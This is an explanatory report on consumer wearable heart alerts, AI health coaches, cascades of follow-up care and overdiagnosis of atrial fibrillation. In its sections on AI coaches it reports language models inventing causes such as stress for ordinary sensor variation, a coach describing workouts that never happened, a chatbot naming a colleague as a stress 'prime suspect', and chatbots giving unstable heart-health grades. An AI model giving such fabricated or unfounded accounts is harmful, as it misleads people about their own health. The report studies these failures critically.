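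Reasons do help when the wearer has information the software lacks. If an alert lists a raised temperature and heart rate, someone who had a vaccination the day before can probably discount it. If it gives the times of the irregular readings, Graham may remember that his strap was loose that afternoon. Companies could easily supply these facts, which concern the measurement rather than the model's inner workings.

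The information companies do provide can be much less useful. Google's Blood Pressure Trends feature produces a monthly report that may warn of high blood pressure. In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust*, Boxall (2026) found small print describing it as "intended for general wellness and informational purposes only" and not for diagnosis. That wording serves a regulatory purpose, but it doesn't include what a worried wearer needs to know about how often the warning is right.

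### Must the model be explainable?

*Explainability* is how far people can be given understandable, usable reasons for an algorithm's output. Whether medical AI needs it is disputed.

People who would require an explanation argue that a model's accuracy in a study does not guarantee its accuracy for a particular person. For example, a model that partly relies on how tightly people wear the strap could do well in a study where everyone wore the watch carefully, then fail in ordinary life. Someone who could inspect the reasons for its alerts might discover the flaw before it caused failures. They also argue that people are entitled to reasons for a judgement about their own body, because they cannot contest it otherwise.

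Their opponents reply that medicine has never required doctors to know how a treatment works before using it. Doctors gave aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. On this view, a model that has proved accurate in good trials is fit to use, even if no one can explain its output. Explanations can also mislead, because they are often simpler approximations of a complex model and may be wrong about what it did. A plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more.

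Both sides usually have a clinician in mind. A cardiologist who sees which part of an ECG the software relied on can look at the trace and disagree, but Graham cannot. For explanations to protect him, companies must either write ones a layperson can use or let regulators and independent researchers inspect their models for him. At present they do little of either. Canali and colleagues found that commercial interests lead manufacturers to share very little about how devices classify and interpret data, and that users then struggle to interpret their readings and may stop trusting the device.

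The accuracy view also becomes more demanding without a clinician. If nobody will check the individual result, the wearer has only the studies to rely on. They need to include people like the wearer, under ordinary conditions, and the company has to repeat them when it changes the software. It would then have to tell the wearer how accurate the studies found the alerts to be, since a figure that only the regulator sees does not help Graham decide what to do.

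For a rhythm alert, the accuracy view seems better, provided that companies meet those demands. It is much harder to apply to an AI coach's free text. Requiring explanations does not solve the problem either, because a coach already produces explanations.

### How an AI coach uses wearable data

Google's Health Coach left public preview in May 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026). The best technical account of how such a system works is *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025). It describes Fitbit Insights explorer, an experimental chat feature that Google ran from October 2024 to February 2025, and an expanded version called Ask Coach.

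Suppose a user types one of Google's sample questions, "Should I start going to bed earlier?" The system works out which measures and dates the question concerns and what sort of calculation it needs. Software then fetches the readings and computes statistics, such as the difference between weekends and weekdays, or readings outside the user's normal range. For harder questions, the language model writes a short program and the system runs it. The model then uses the results and standing instructions from Google to write the reply.

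Ordinary code therefore does the calculations and a language model describes the results, which should prevent many arithmetic mistakes. But the sensors record when someone slept but not why they slept badly, so any cause given in the reply must come from something other than the sensor data.

One possible source is Ask Coach's memory, which stores short notes from earlier conversations and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. In one of Google's examples, a question about improving sleep quality brings up the note "Watches TV late at night". The note may well be relevant, but it suggests a cause before anyone has checked whether this person sleeps worse after watching television.

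An AI health coach can get facts wrong as well as causes. An early hands-on report found that Google's Health Coach described workouts that had never happened and gave "pretty shallow" advice, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026). Users can easily spot an invented workout because they know whether they exercised, but it is harder for them to spot an invented reason for a bad night's sleep.

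### Stories from ordinary variation

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models invent such reasons. They used data from three long-running studies of American college students to find days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student. They asked three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) to explain what might have caused each low.

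"Unusually low" meant at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average. If daily values follow a bell curve, about 16% of days fall that low through ordinary variation, or roughly one day a week. Many of these low values may have had no particular cause.

The researchers used 829 such days. For each, they varied how much data the models received and whether the prompt included an instruction to stay within the evidence, which produced 14,922 explanations. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked every explanation against 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it named a cause that the data did not support or inferred a psychological state. The score was the share of questions answered yes.

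Without the extra instructions, the average score was between 0.14 and 0.17 in the three datasets, or slightly more than two kinds of overreach per explanation. The models usually described the unusual day and the order of events correctly. They then added a cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, that the data did not establish.

Telling the models to stay within the evidence cut the average scores by 37% to 42%. GPT-5-nano improved most, from about 0.21 to 0.08, while Qwen barely changed in one dataset. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because a model can hedge and still overreach. "This may reflect stress" is more cautious than "this was stress", but no better supported if the data contain nothing about stress.

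Giving the models more data helped less reliably. In two datasets, the average score fell when the models also received information such as phone use, location and term dates. In the third, where they received the student's own classes and deadlines, the score stayed at about 0.17. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details give a model more material for a plausible story without showing that the story is true. This is awkward for companies whose coaches invite users to connect more of their records.

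The study is limited by its small models and student users, and it did not test a commercial coach. Judging overreach is also partly subjective. When two of the researchers marked 100 explanations themselves, they agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all. The exact scores therefore deserve less confidence than the general pattern, which appeared in all three datasets.

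The same thing can happen with stronger models when users ask leading questions. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) mentions an engineer in India who gave Claude his calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named one colleague, who had no say in the matter, as a "prime suspect". But someone who meets with ten colleagues will have a higher average heart rate with one of them than with the others even if none of them is stressful, because coffee, stairs and the time of day would be enough to produce a ranking.

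### Different grades from the same data

In January 2026 a Washington Post columnist connected ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had just launched. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), the column as republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that he asked for a simple heart health score and got an F. His doctor disagreed, and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test.

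Adding his medical records raised the grade to a D. When he asked the same question repeatedly, the grade ranged from F to B. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave grades from C to B-.

Some variation is normal for a language model, which usually chooses among likely next words with some randomness. A classifier would normally give the same output every time for the same recording. The columnist also found that ChatGPT sometimes failed to carry over his age and sex between conversations, or left out recent blood tests it could have used. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wild swings, but that the system might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next.

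The analysis also relied on weak measurements. The F was based largely on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that the watch underestimates VO2 max by 13% on average. His recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the change came from the device rather than his heart. ChatGPT treated it as a health signal anyway. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis "baseless".

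This was one user with a product in early testing, and OpenAI said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Stability would solve only part of the problem, because a steady grade would look more trustworthy but be just as hard to check. A letter grade for heart health, like a readiness score, has no agreed meaning. Both companies say their products are not for clinical assessment, so, as the columnist pointed out, the chatbots could have declined to give a grade.

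### What the companies test

According to Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach*, Google assesses its coach on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, with over 1 million human annotations. Google has also cited more than 100,000 hours of human evaluation, some of it by specialists in fields such as family medicine and sleep. These figures show how much evaluation was done, but a user would need to know how often the answers were wrong.

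The choice of test questions matters too. Winslow and colleagues built sets of 385 and 415 realistic questions for human raters, and a set of 19,490 meant to provoke harmful answers. They then released Insights explorer in stages to over 13,000 consenting users, which exposed problems that the initial testing had missed. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) analysed a separate Google Fitbit set of 1,750 fitness questions and classified every one as low-risk and single-turn. Such questions don't test how a system responds to someone like Graham, who has just had an alert and keeps asking follow-up questions late into the evening.

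Another common method is to ask people which answer they prefer. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), raters compared coaching plans based on a person's wearable data with generic plans. They preferred the personalised plan in 175 of 245 comparisons (71.4%, 95% confidence interval 65.5% to 76.7%), and favoured it by a similar margin when asked which plan people would be more likely to follow. That matters because advice is useless if nobody follows it. But these ratings don't show that the personalised plans made anyone healthier, and raters would probably also prefer a confident explanation of why someone slept badly, whether or not it was true.

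### What wearers understand and whom they trust

Cromwell Hospital, a private hospital in London, commissioned a poll of 2,000 UK adults and found that 46% actively track their health with a watch, phone or ring. Of these, 23% said they don't know what most of the information means, and 60% had looked at data they didn't understand. Boxall applied the 60% to all respondents, but in the hospital's account it seems to cover only those who track their health, which would be about 28% of the adults polled. The hospital sells heart checks, so it has an interest in the result.

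Only 17% said they understood readings that could be linked to an irregular heart rhythm, compared with 46% for heart rate. Even these figures may overstate understanding, because the poll measured how well people think they understand. A wearer who mistakenly believes that no alert means no disease would presumably report no difficulty. Showing people an alert and asking them how likely it is to be right would be more informative.

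EMARKETER, a market research company, reports that 61% of wearable owners are confident in diagnoses or treatments based on their device's heart data. Karow (2026), in *Too Much Trust?*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, calls this subject the "accuracy perception gap". *Key stakeholder views on atrial fibrillation screening*, however, found some evidence that consumers trust wearables less than a test interpreted by a doctor. In one study it covered, 92% said they would take a device's diagnosis to a health professional.

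People may not respond to alerts the way they say they would. In the Cromwell poll, 24% had completely ignored health alerts, most often about heart rate. When people didn't understand their data, 61% searched online and 30% ignored it. Ignoring an alert can be reasonable, particularly after several false ones, but wearers who aren't told an alert's predictive value have to guess which ones to ignore.

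Users are told to see a doctor to settle the matter, advice that Boxall complains AI coaches always fall back on. But clinicians may not trust the data as much as the wearer does. Only 9% of healthcare providers find more than three-quarters of the data from consumer wearables useful, according to EMARKETER. When Boxall took his own readings to several medical appointments in the autumn of 2026, doctors, nurses and paramedics all told him that the devices weren't very reliable, and their own tests found nothing wrong.

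## How an alert leads to appointments, tests and treatment

Graham's alert led to a series of tests, a yearly scan and a decision about a drug. Nobody involved did anything obviously wrong, which is typical of a cascade of care.

### The cascade effect

In *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*, Mold and Stein (1986) described a chain of events that is very hard to stop once it starts. Each response tends to be more complicated, costly or risky than the one before, until the chain ends in avoidable harm. According to Medical Algorithms' *Cascade effect*, the risk factors they listed include incomplete information about the patient, a wrong or misread test result, underestimating the risk of an intervention, and feeling a need to act. A watch alert can involve all four. The GP may not know the wearer well, the alert may be wrong, the follow-up tests seem harmless, and the patient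 is worried.

Ganguli (2022), in *Curbing Cascades of Care*, gives the example of Rodrigo, a healthy 30-year-old whose doctor hears a probably harmless heart murmur at a routine check-up. The doctor orders an ultrasound scan, which suggests high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A cardiologist then admits Rodrigo to hospital, passes a thin tube into his heart to measure the pressure directly, and finds that it is normal. Each step follows sensibly from the last, but the result is that a healthy man goes into hospital for an invasive procedure.

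The mistake is to judge each test only by its own risk. Suppose the first test does harm h₁, and has a chance p₁ of prompting a second test that does harm h₂, and so on. The expected harm of ordering the first test is then:

h₁ + p₁h₂ + p₁p₂h₃ + …

An ultrasound scan does almost no harm itself, so nearly all of its expected harm comes from the tests and treatment that follow. Follow-up care can also account for most of the financial cost. Ganguli reports that cascades after unnecessary ECGs before cataract surgery may cost Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, $35 million a year, on average ten times as much as the ECGs themselves. The benefits of later tests also count, because some find a serious and treatable disease.

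### From the wrist to the first appointment

The Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded and Stanford researchers led, is one of the largest studies of what happens after a rhythm alert. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, enrolled 419,297 people who said they did not have atrial fibrillation. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52%) got an alert, including about 3% of those aged 65 or over.

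The alert advises anyone without a diagnosis of AF to talk to their doctor. Stanford Medicine (2019) reported that 76% of alerted people who answered a survey had contacted either the study's video doctors or another clinician. Only 64% answered, so the true figure could be as low as 48% if none of the others contacted a clinician. Ordinary readings seem to prompt far fewer people to do so. Halsey (2025) reported in *Most People Who Monitor Health with Wearable Devices Don't Share Data* that only a quarter of people who monitor their own heart health discuss the data with a doctor.

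Some of these appointments were avoidable. According to Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019), 15% of the people who answered the survey reported having AF before they enrolled. Apple asks users to confirm that they have no such diagnosis before they turn the feature on, but relies on their answer. A more effective check at setup could prevent some cascades.

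Of the people who answered the survey, 57% had contacted a clinician outside the study. Among these roughly 780 people, 28% started a new medication, 33% got a referral to a specialist and 36% had further tests. Some of this care was probably appropriate, since some of these people did have AF. The survey results do not include which tests they had or what the tests found.

Wyatt, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse*, searched clinical notes from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, for the first four months after Apple released the alert. They found 264 patients who had come in because their Apple Watch had detected an abnormal pulse. About 60% had a clinic ECG, 39% wore a heart monitor, 24% had a chest X-ray and 23% had an ultrasound scan of the heart. Patients with symptoms were more likely to have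 tests, but 61% of those without symptoms also had tests.

Testing also varied with where patients went first. Emergency departments gave 62% of them a chest X-ray and 71% blood tests, compared with 18% and 13% in primary care. This may be partly because the emergency patients were more ill. Of the 14 who had received an alert, only one had no symptoms. But a frightened wearer who goes to an emergency department at night will probably have more tests than one who waits to see a GP.

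Doctors newly diagnosed a significant heart-rhythm disorder in 30 of the 264 patients (11.4%). Only 41 patients had notes that definitely mentioned an alert, and 6 of them received a diagnosis. Of the 15 alerted patients who, like Graham, had no symptoms, 1 received a diagnosis. At that rate, doctors would have to evaluate 15 such people to make one diagnosis, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3 to 287).

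Wyatt and colleagues thought the low yield suggested a high rate of false positives. It may, but correct alerts could also have failed to produce new diagnoses. Of the 264 patients, 22% already had AF, so they could not be newly diagnosed with it. Twelve of the 41 patients with a definite alert had no diagnostic tests. Data collection also stopped at the end of the four months, so patients who came in late had little time to get a diagnosis.

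### Why 34% and 84% are both reported as confirmation rates

In the Apple Heart Study, participants who received an alert were supposed to have a video appointment, and 945 did. The study then posted an adhesive ECG patch to 658 of them, to wear for up to a week, and 450 returned one with usable data. These 450 had put the patch on an average of 13 days after the alert, and it recorded atrial fibrillation in 34% of them (97.5% confidence interval 29% to 39%).

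The 84% comes from people whose watch alerted them again while they were wearing the patch. It is the share of those new alerts for which the ECG showed AF at the same moment (95% confidence interval 76% to 92%). The watch sends an alert only after several irregular pulse readings. When a single reading was irregular, the ECG showed AF 71% of the time.

The 34% figure is the chance that a week of recording, begun about two weeks after an alert, will find AF. The 84% figure is the chance that the heart is in AF at the moment of a repeat alert. A doctor deciding whether to order a patch needs the 34% figure, but the 84% figure is better evidence of how well the algorithm works.

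The study doesn't establish how often a first alert is right. The 34% is probably too low, because AF can come and go and may have stopped before the patch went on. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* suggests this explanation. The 84% is probably too high, because people who get a second alert within weeks are likely to have AF more often than people who get only one. If first alerts had also been right 84% of the time, the patch must have missed about six in ten of the people who had AF, which is possible but can't be confirmed from the study. Only 21% of those who got an alert returned a usable patch, and they may have differed from the rest.

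This uncertainty contributes to the cascade. A normal result doesn't rule out AF, so there is always a case for monitoring longer. Two weeks of recording will find AF in more people than one week will, and a month will find it in still more. The doctor and patient therefore have to decide when to stop looking.

### Repeating the test at home

Many watches can take an ECG, so the wearer can repeat the test before anyone makes a referral. Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, tested a fixed procedure for this among participants in MIPACT, a University of Michigan study that gave people an Apple Watch and a home blood pressure cuff. Between March and July 2019, researchers asked new participants to get in touch if either device notified them of an irregular heartbeat. Those who did were asked to take six watch ECGs, ideally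 two a day for three days, which a clinician then read. Only people with an abnormal or unclear recording received a seven-day monitor.

Of the 59 people who sent at least one recording, 52 had a normal rhythm and 2 had a normal but slow one. The recordings showed atrial fibrillation (AF) in 3 people and were inconclusive in 2, so the researchers posted monitors to 5 people instead of 59. The monitors confirmed AF in 2 of the 3 people whose recordings had shown it. Two other participants had gone to their own doctors, who diagnosed AF. The paper reports five cases in total, but these figures add up to four.

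Normal recordings over three days do not prove that the original notifications were wrong. But when the researchers checked medical records more than three years later, they found only one further diagnosis of AF, in a person whose ECGs had been inconclusive. None of the 52 people with normal recordings had a recorded diagnosis. With a group that small, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, and the records would not include undiagnosed AF.

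These results are weak evidence of how accurate the watch's own alerts are, because 71 of the 86 eligible participants had received their notification from the blood pressure cuff and only 1 from the watch alone. They are better evidence about the follow-up procedure, which spared most people further tests and apparently missed few cases that mattered. But the procedure can only help people who use it, and 15 of the 74 people whom the researchers asked for recordings sent none.

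### Different doctors, different next steps

What happens after an alert depends a great deal on the doctor. In *Physician Responses to Apple Watch-Detected Irregular Rhythm Alerts*, Demkowicz, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) sent invented cases to 636 doctors at Yale and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Each case described a 60-year-old with no symptoms who had received one or more alerts. The researchers varied the patient's sex, race, number of alerts and stroke risk factors.

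The 95 doctors who replied chose at least one test in 191 of 192 cases, and 2.3 tests on average. The most common was an ECG, in 96% of cases, which is hardly excessive because it is cheap, painless and the obvious way to check a rhythm alert. Other choices are harder to defend. The doctors would have ordered a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard, in 10% of cases, and in 25% they would have started a drug, most often aspirin, before anyone had confirmed the diagnosis.

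The doctors' specialties made a large difference:

| Share of cases in which doctors chose it | Primary care | Emergency medicine | Cardiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer heart-rhythm monitoring | 84% | 46% | 94% |
| Referral to another specialty | 14% | 30% | 16% |
| Blood test for strain on the heart (BNP) | 8% | 20% | 2% |
| Drugs to control heart rhythm or rate | 16% | 4% | 23% |

The patient's characteristics made much less difference. This is surprising because diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk of stroke in someone with AF, so they should affect how hard a doctor looks for it. But the sample was so small that the researchers could easily have missed moderate differences. Only 15% of the doctors replied, and the researchers counted "somewhat likely" as choosing a test, so doctors may order fewer tests in practice than these results suggest.

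*Wearables in Wales* (Barrington, Yousef and Subbe, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of all 102 consultant cardiologists in Wales, of whom 25 replied. Eleven of them (44%) had diagnosed AF from a wearable's data alone, and 10 of those 11 (91%) had then prescribed an anticoagulant or changed the patient's drugs without further tests. Their patients avoided a series of tests, but some may have started long-term treatment because of a mistaken reading.

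This may be less reckless than it sounds, because an ECG recording from a watch gives a cardiologist much better evidence than a pulse alert does. In an earlier international survey that Barrington and colleagues cite, 83% of 539 cardiologists said they would diagnose AF from a wearable's single-lead ECG. But most of them were heart-rhythm specialists, who are probably more comfortable with such recordings than GPs are.

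### Why doctors carry on

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked American internists (doctors who treat adults) about cascades that began with an unexpected test result. They received 376 eligible responses, a response rate of 44.7%. Almost all the doctors (99.4%) had seen such cascades. Most had seen some with no important outcome (94.4%) and some that uncovered something important and treatable, such as a chronic disease or a cancer (90.9%).

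At least once a month, 31.1% of doctors saw a cascade with no important outcome, and 14.8% saw one that uncovered something important. These figures are more informative than a comparison the physicians John Mandrola and Daniel Morgan made in a commentary quoted in MDLinx's *99% of doctors have faced this diagnostic dilemma*. They correctly pointed out that nearly as many doctors reported good outcomes as harmful ones, but that comparison counts doctors who have ever seen such a cascade, and most doctors will have seen both kinds after enough years in practice.

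Doctors in the survey also explained why they had pursued their most recent finding, and they could give more than one reason. The most common was that the finding seemed clinically important (59.1%). They also cited the norms of their practice or community (43.7%), fear of being sued (30.8%), a patient's request (20.1%) and another doctor's advice (19.5%). Almost half thought the further tests in their most recent cascade had not really been needed, according to Advisory Board (2020).

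Few of these doctors had been sued for failing to follow up an incidental finding. About a fifth had faced a malpractice suit of some kind, and about 11.4% of those suits involved such a failure, which would be about 2% of all respondents. Their fear of being sued is still understandable, because a doctor may end up in court for missing a cancer but is unlikely to face any consequences for ordering an unnecessary scan. Doctors under that pressure will tend to order more tests than their patients need.

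Good outcomes may encourage more testing too. A third of the doctors said that a cascade that found something important had made them more likely to order the same initial test again. A similar share of those who had seen a cascade find nothing important said it had made them less likely to. These effects may not cancel out, because people remember dramatic cases best, and a doctor will probably remember finding a cancer by chance for longer than a dozen normal scans.

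Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that memory may have distorted their results in this way, making cascades with important findings or harm seem more common than they were and uneventful ones seem less common. Most of the cascades began with a test that a clinician had ordered, often a scan, rather than with a watch, so the survey is more relevant to Graham's widened aorta than to his original alert.

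### Invasive tests and treatment

Invasive tests and treatment can do more serious harm. In the same survey, 77.2% of the doctors had seen a cascade lead to an invasive test, 54.8% to an emergency department visit and 50.6% to a hospital admission. Psychological harm to patients was reported by 68.4% of the doctors, the burden of treatment by 65.4%, financial harm by 57.5% and physical harm by 15.6%. These figures show how many doctors had seen each outcome, so they don't measure how likely a particular patient is to be harmed. The survey also didn't measure patients' out-of-pocket costs, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Research Briefs*.

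By this stage, each person has more reason to continue. The patient has already spent time and money, and the specialist may assume that the referring doctor had good reason for concern. It is also harder to do nothing about a named condition than about a number on a screen. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that doctors in EQUAL, a trial of smartwatch screening in older people at high risk of stroke, started every patient they diagnosed with AF on an anticoagulant. That may be reasonable for those patients, but it is less clearly right for someone like Graham.

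The best evidence that wearables affect treatment comes from people who already know they have AF. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* (Wang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) used University of Utah health system records to compare 125 patients whose notes showed that they used a wearable with 500 whose notes did not mention one. It matched the groups on factors including age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation, other illnesses and earlier treatment, and followed both for 90 days.

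During that time, 17.6% of the wearable users and 7.4% of the others had an ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to block irregular signals. A cardioversion, which resets the heart's rhythm, usually with an electric shock, was also more common among wearable users (14.4% against 8.4%). The two groups had almost the same average pulse rates, at 75.0 and 75.8 beats per minute, and similar numbers of telephone notes.

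The study doesn't establish that wearables lead to unnecessary procedures. Someone already considering an ablation may buy a watch to track their rhythm, or may be more likely to mention having one to a cardiologist. Matching can't account for differences that the records don't contain. Pulse rate is also a poor measure of whether an ablation was worthwhile, because the main aims are to relieve symptoms and keep the heart in a normal rhythm. Wang and colleagues had no reliable data on symptoms, and said they could not judge whether the extra care was appropriate.

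### The cost of following up every alert

Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* that following up every smartwatch alert with a seven-day ECG patch would produce 31 million days of recordings. They assumed 560 million smartwatch users worldwide and an alert rate of 0.8%, the average in the Apple and Fitbit studies, which means 4.5 million people would get an alert. The estimate covers only the first few months of use, and the total would keep growing.

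The figure is best treated as an upper limit, because only about a fifth of alerted people in those studies returned a patch. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the monitoring would confirm 3.5 million cases of AF, but this is hard to reconcile with the studies they cite, in which about a third of the returned patches showed AF. That rate would give about 1.5 million cases.

Their main concern is which patients would go without monitoring. Clinics have a limited number of monitors and staff to read the recordings, and public health budgets or insurers, rather than the watch company, pay for the monitoring. Experts recommend at least 72 hours of monitoring for people who have just had a stroke, but many get less because of cost and limited access. Finding AF in these patients is especially valuable because they are at high risk of another stroke.

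A clinic that gave its monitors to the people most likely to have AF could prevent fewer strokes than one that gave priority to stroke patients. Monitoring finds AF in about a third of people with a watch alert, compared with 15% to 24% of stroke patients. But a younger watch wearer with AF may have such a low risk of stroke that an anticoagulant would do them no good, whereas a stroke patient with AF probably needs one.

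### What the studies cannot show about net harm

None of this evidence can show whether rhythm alerts do more harm than good. Everyone in the Apple Heart Study had the feature turned on, so there was no comparison group to show how many diagnoses, tests and complications would have happened without it. The Mayo review covered only people who went to a clinic and whose doctor wrote "Apple Watch" in the notes. The Yale and UCSF survey asked doctors about hypothetical patients, and Ganguli and colleagues relied on doctors' memories. Wang and colleagues had a comparison group but did not assign people to it at random.

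Overdiagnosis makes the problem worse because it looks like successful treatment in a medical record. If a patient takes an anticoagulant and never has a stroke, the record will not show whether the drug prevented one. To measure the effect of alerts, researchers would have to randomly turn them on for some people and leave them off for others, then count strokes, bleeding, complications and costs in both groups for years. Trials of early detection come closest to this.

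Early detection could also reduce some kinds of care. *Healthcare resource utilization following ECG sensor patch screening for atrial fibrillation* (2020) compared 1,718 people who had worn a screening patch with 3,371 similar members of the same health plan. Over the following year, the screened group had 43% more cardiology visits but 20% fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions. The comparison was not randomised, and people who volunteer for screening may look after themselves better in general. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every extra appointment is a net cost.

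Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of patients who had already had an ablation, described in the American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026). Patients who took their own watch ECGs had fewer than half as many unplanned hospital admissions as those who had standard care (rate ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.82), and their doctors detected returning rhythm problems sooner. Unlike Graham, these patients had a known disease and a medical team expecting their recordings. The trial suggests that such medical arrangements matter at least as much as the watch itself.

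### Guidelines, decision aids and confirmation before referral

Doctors mostly ask for guidelines. In the 2019 survey, 53.2% said they knew of no guidelines for their most recent finding, and 62.8% thought accessible guidelines would reduce the harm from cascades. None of the Welsh cardiologists had a local guideline on diagnosing AF from a wearable, and the advice from elsewhere conflicted. European guidance allowed a diagnosis from a 30-second single-lead ECG on a wearable, while NICE, the British body that issues clinical guidance, did not support using consumer devices for this.

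Guidelines could make practice more consistent without reducing the number of tests. Ganguli and colleagues warn that some guidelines lead doctors to follow up more findings, or to follow them up more intensively, than they otherwise would. *Stopping the Flood* notes that cascades can occur even when doctors have information that puts a finding in context, so better information may not be enough either. A useful guideline on watch alerts would therefore have to specify when to stop testing, such as after a certain number of normal recordings for a person with a given risk of stroke. The guideline might also reassure doctors who keep testing mainly because they fear being sued.

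Among the doctors, 44.6% supported decision aids, which help patients and doctors weigh up the options together. Mulligan, Ganguli and Rudin (2022), in *Promoting Patient Clinician Conversations to Reduce Cascades of Care*, found that most patients saw no disadvantages to medical tests and assumed that more were better, while doctors were often unsure how to discuss unexpected findings. To address this, they designed a website, a video and a quiz for patients to use before an appointment, along with reference material for doctors and figures comparing each doctor's test ordering with colleagues'. In 2022 they were still testing the package in a randomised trial.

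Such materials would reach a watch wearer rather late. Ganguli distinguishes avoiding an unnecessary first test from limiting a cascade that has already begun, and argues that the second is harder because nobody can unsee a result. Graham has already had the first test by the time he reaches the GP's waiting room. A decision aid would be most useful during setup, when he could still decide whether he wants the feature. Its effect may be modest later, since only a fifth of the doctors said they had continued a cascade because the patient asked them to.

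Confirming alerts before referral seems the most promising remedy, because it acts early in the chain and researchers have tried it. In the Michigan study, fewer than one in ten people who sent recordings needed a monitor. Apple's hypertension feature already asks wearers to take a week of cuff readings before they see a clinician. For rhythm alerts, companies could prompt wearers to take a set number of ECGs over several days and explain what to do if they are all normal. Few people seem to record ECGs unprompted. In the Mayo review, only 33 of 264 patients had recorded one on their watch, though many probably had older models without that function.

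Somebody still has to read the recordings. Johnson and colleagues suggest that AI could do most of this and pass only abnormal ECGs to the health service. In a trial that Johnson led, an AI system was 14 times less likely than human technicians to miss an important rhythm problem in recordings from heart monitors. But over a week of monitoring, about 8% of people would get a false positive from the AI, compared with 3% from the technicians. That is a significant drawback for people who are only being monitored because of a possible false alarm, so a person should probably check the AI's positive results before anyone acts on them.

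Johnson and colleagues would also reserve long-term monitoring for people who receive an alert and are at high risk of stroke or heart failure. Under that rule, Graham, who is 47 and otherwise healthy, would take his six ECGs over three days and stop if they were normal. He would avoid the patch, the ultrasound scan and the yearly checks on his aorta. His doctors would also never find his few minutes of AF, which would matter only if treatment would have helped him.

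## When a correct finding may not help

Graham's diagnosis was correct, but it helps him only if the AF would have led to a stroke and treatment can prevent that stroke without causing a serious bleed. Nobody can know this for Graham, but researchers can estimate it for large groups, and their results so far are mixed.

### How overdiagnosis differs from a false positive

Doctors can correct a false positive by checking it with a better test. In the EQUAL smartwatch trial, for example, 37 wearers had at least one watch ECG initially labeled AF, according to TCTMD. Clinicians diagnosed AF in 20 of them and not in the other 17, which gives a positive predictive value of 54%.

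Some of those 20 people may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that their AF would never have harmed them. Rereading their ECGs would not reveal which ones, because the ECGs correctly showed AF. A more accurate algorithm would spare people like the other 17 a false alarm, but it could also increase overdiagnosis by detecting brief, silent AF that a less accurate one would miss.

Doctors could be sure that Graham was overdiagnosed only after his death, and only if he had gone untreated and died of something else without AF ever having harmed him. If he were treated and AF did him no harm, they could not tell whether the treatment had prevented it or AF would never have harmed him anyway.

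Overdiagnosis also produces satisfied patients. Someone who learns of a silent heart condition, takes the tablets and stays well will naturally credit the watch, and their doctor may too. A device that finds more harmless AF will therefore have more grateful users.

### How trials reveal it

Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing people assigned at random to screening or usual care. With enough participants, both groups should contain about the same number of people with AF. The screened group will have more diagnoses at first. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the usual-care group will catch up as people develop symptoms or have routine checks. If the usual-care group never catches up, screening has found some AF that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed.

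A stroke can be the first sign of hidden AF, so the trial also has to count strokes. If the screened group has many more diagnoses than the unscreened group but about as many strokes, much of the extra AF was probably harmless or the treatment did little good.

National statistics can also reveal overdiagnosis. In South Korea, many healthy people began having ultrasound scans of the thyroid, a gland in the neck. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times higher in 2011 than in 1993, while deaths had hardly changed. A real epidemic of dangerous cancers would have killed more people, and better treatment is unlikely to have offset such a large rise so exactly.

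### Longer monitoring finds rarer AF

Suppose a person has λ episodes of AF a year on average, at random times, and wears a monitor that catches every episode. The chance that it records at least one in *t* years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

The results depend heavily on how often the person has AF:

| How often the person has AF | Two weeks of monitoring | Six months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 86% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
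| Monthly | 37% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Yearly | 4% | 39% | 95% |

A two-week patch finds most people who have AF every week but very few who have it once a year. Monitoring for three years finds nearly everyone in both groups. The extra people it finds therefore mostly spend very little time in AF, which presumably gives clots less opportunity to form.

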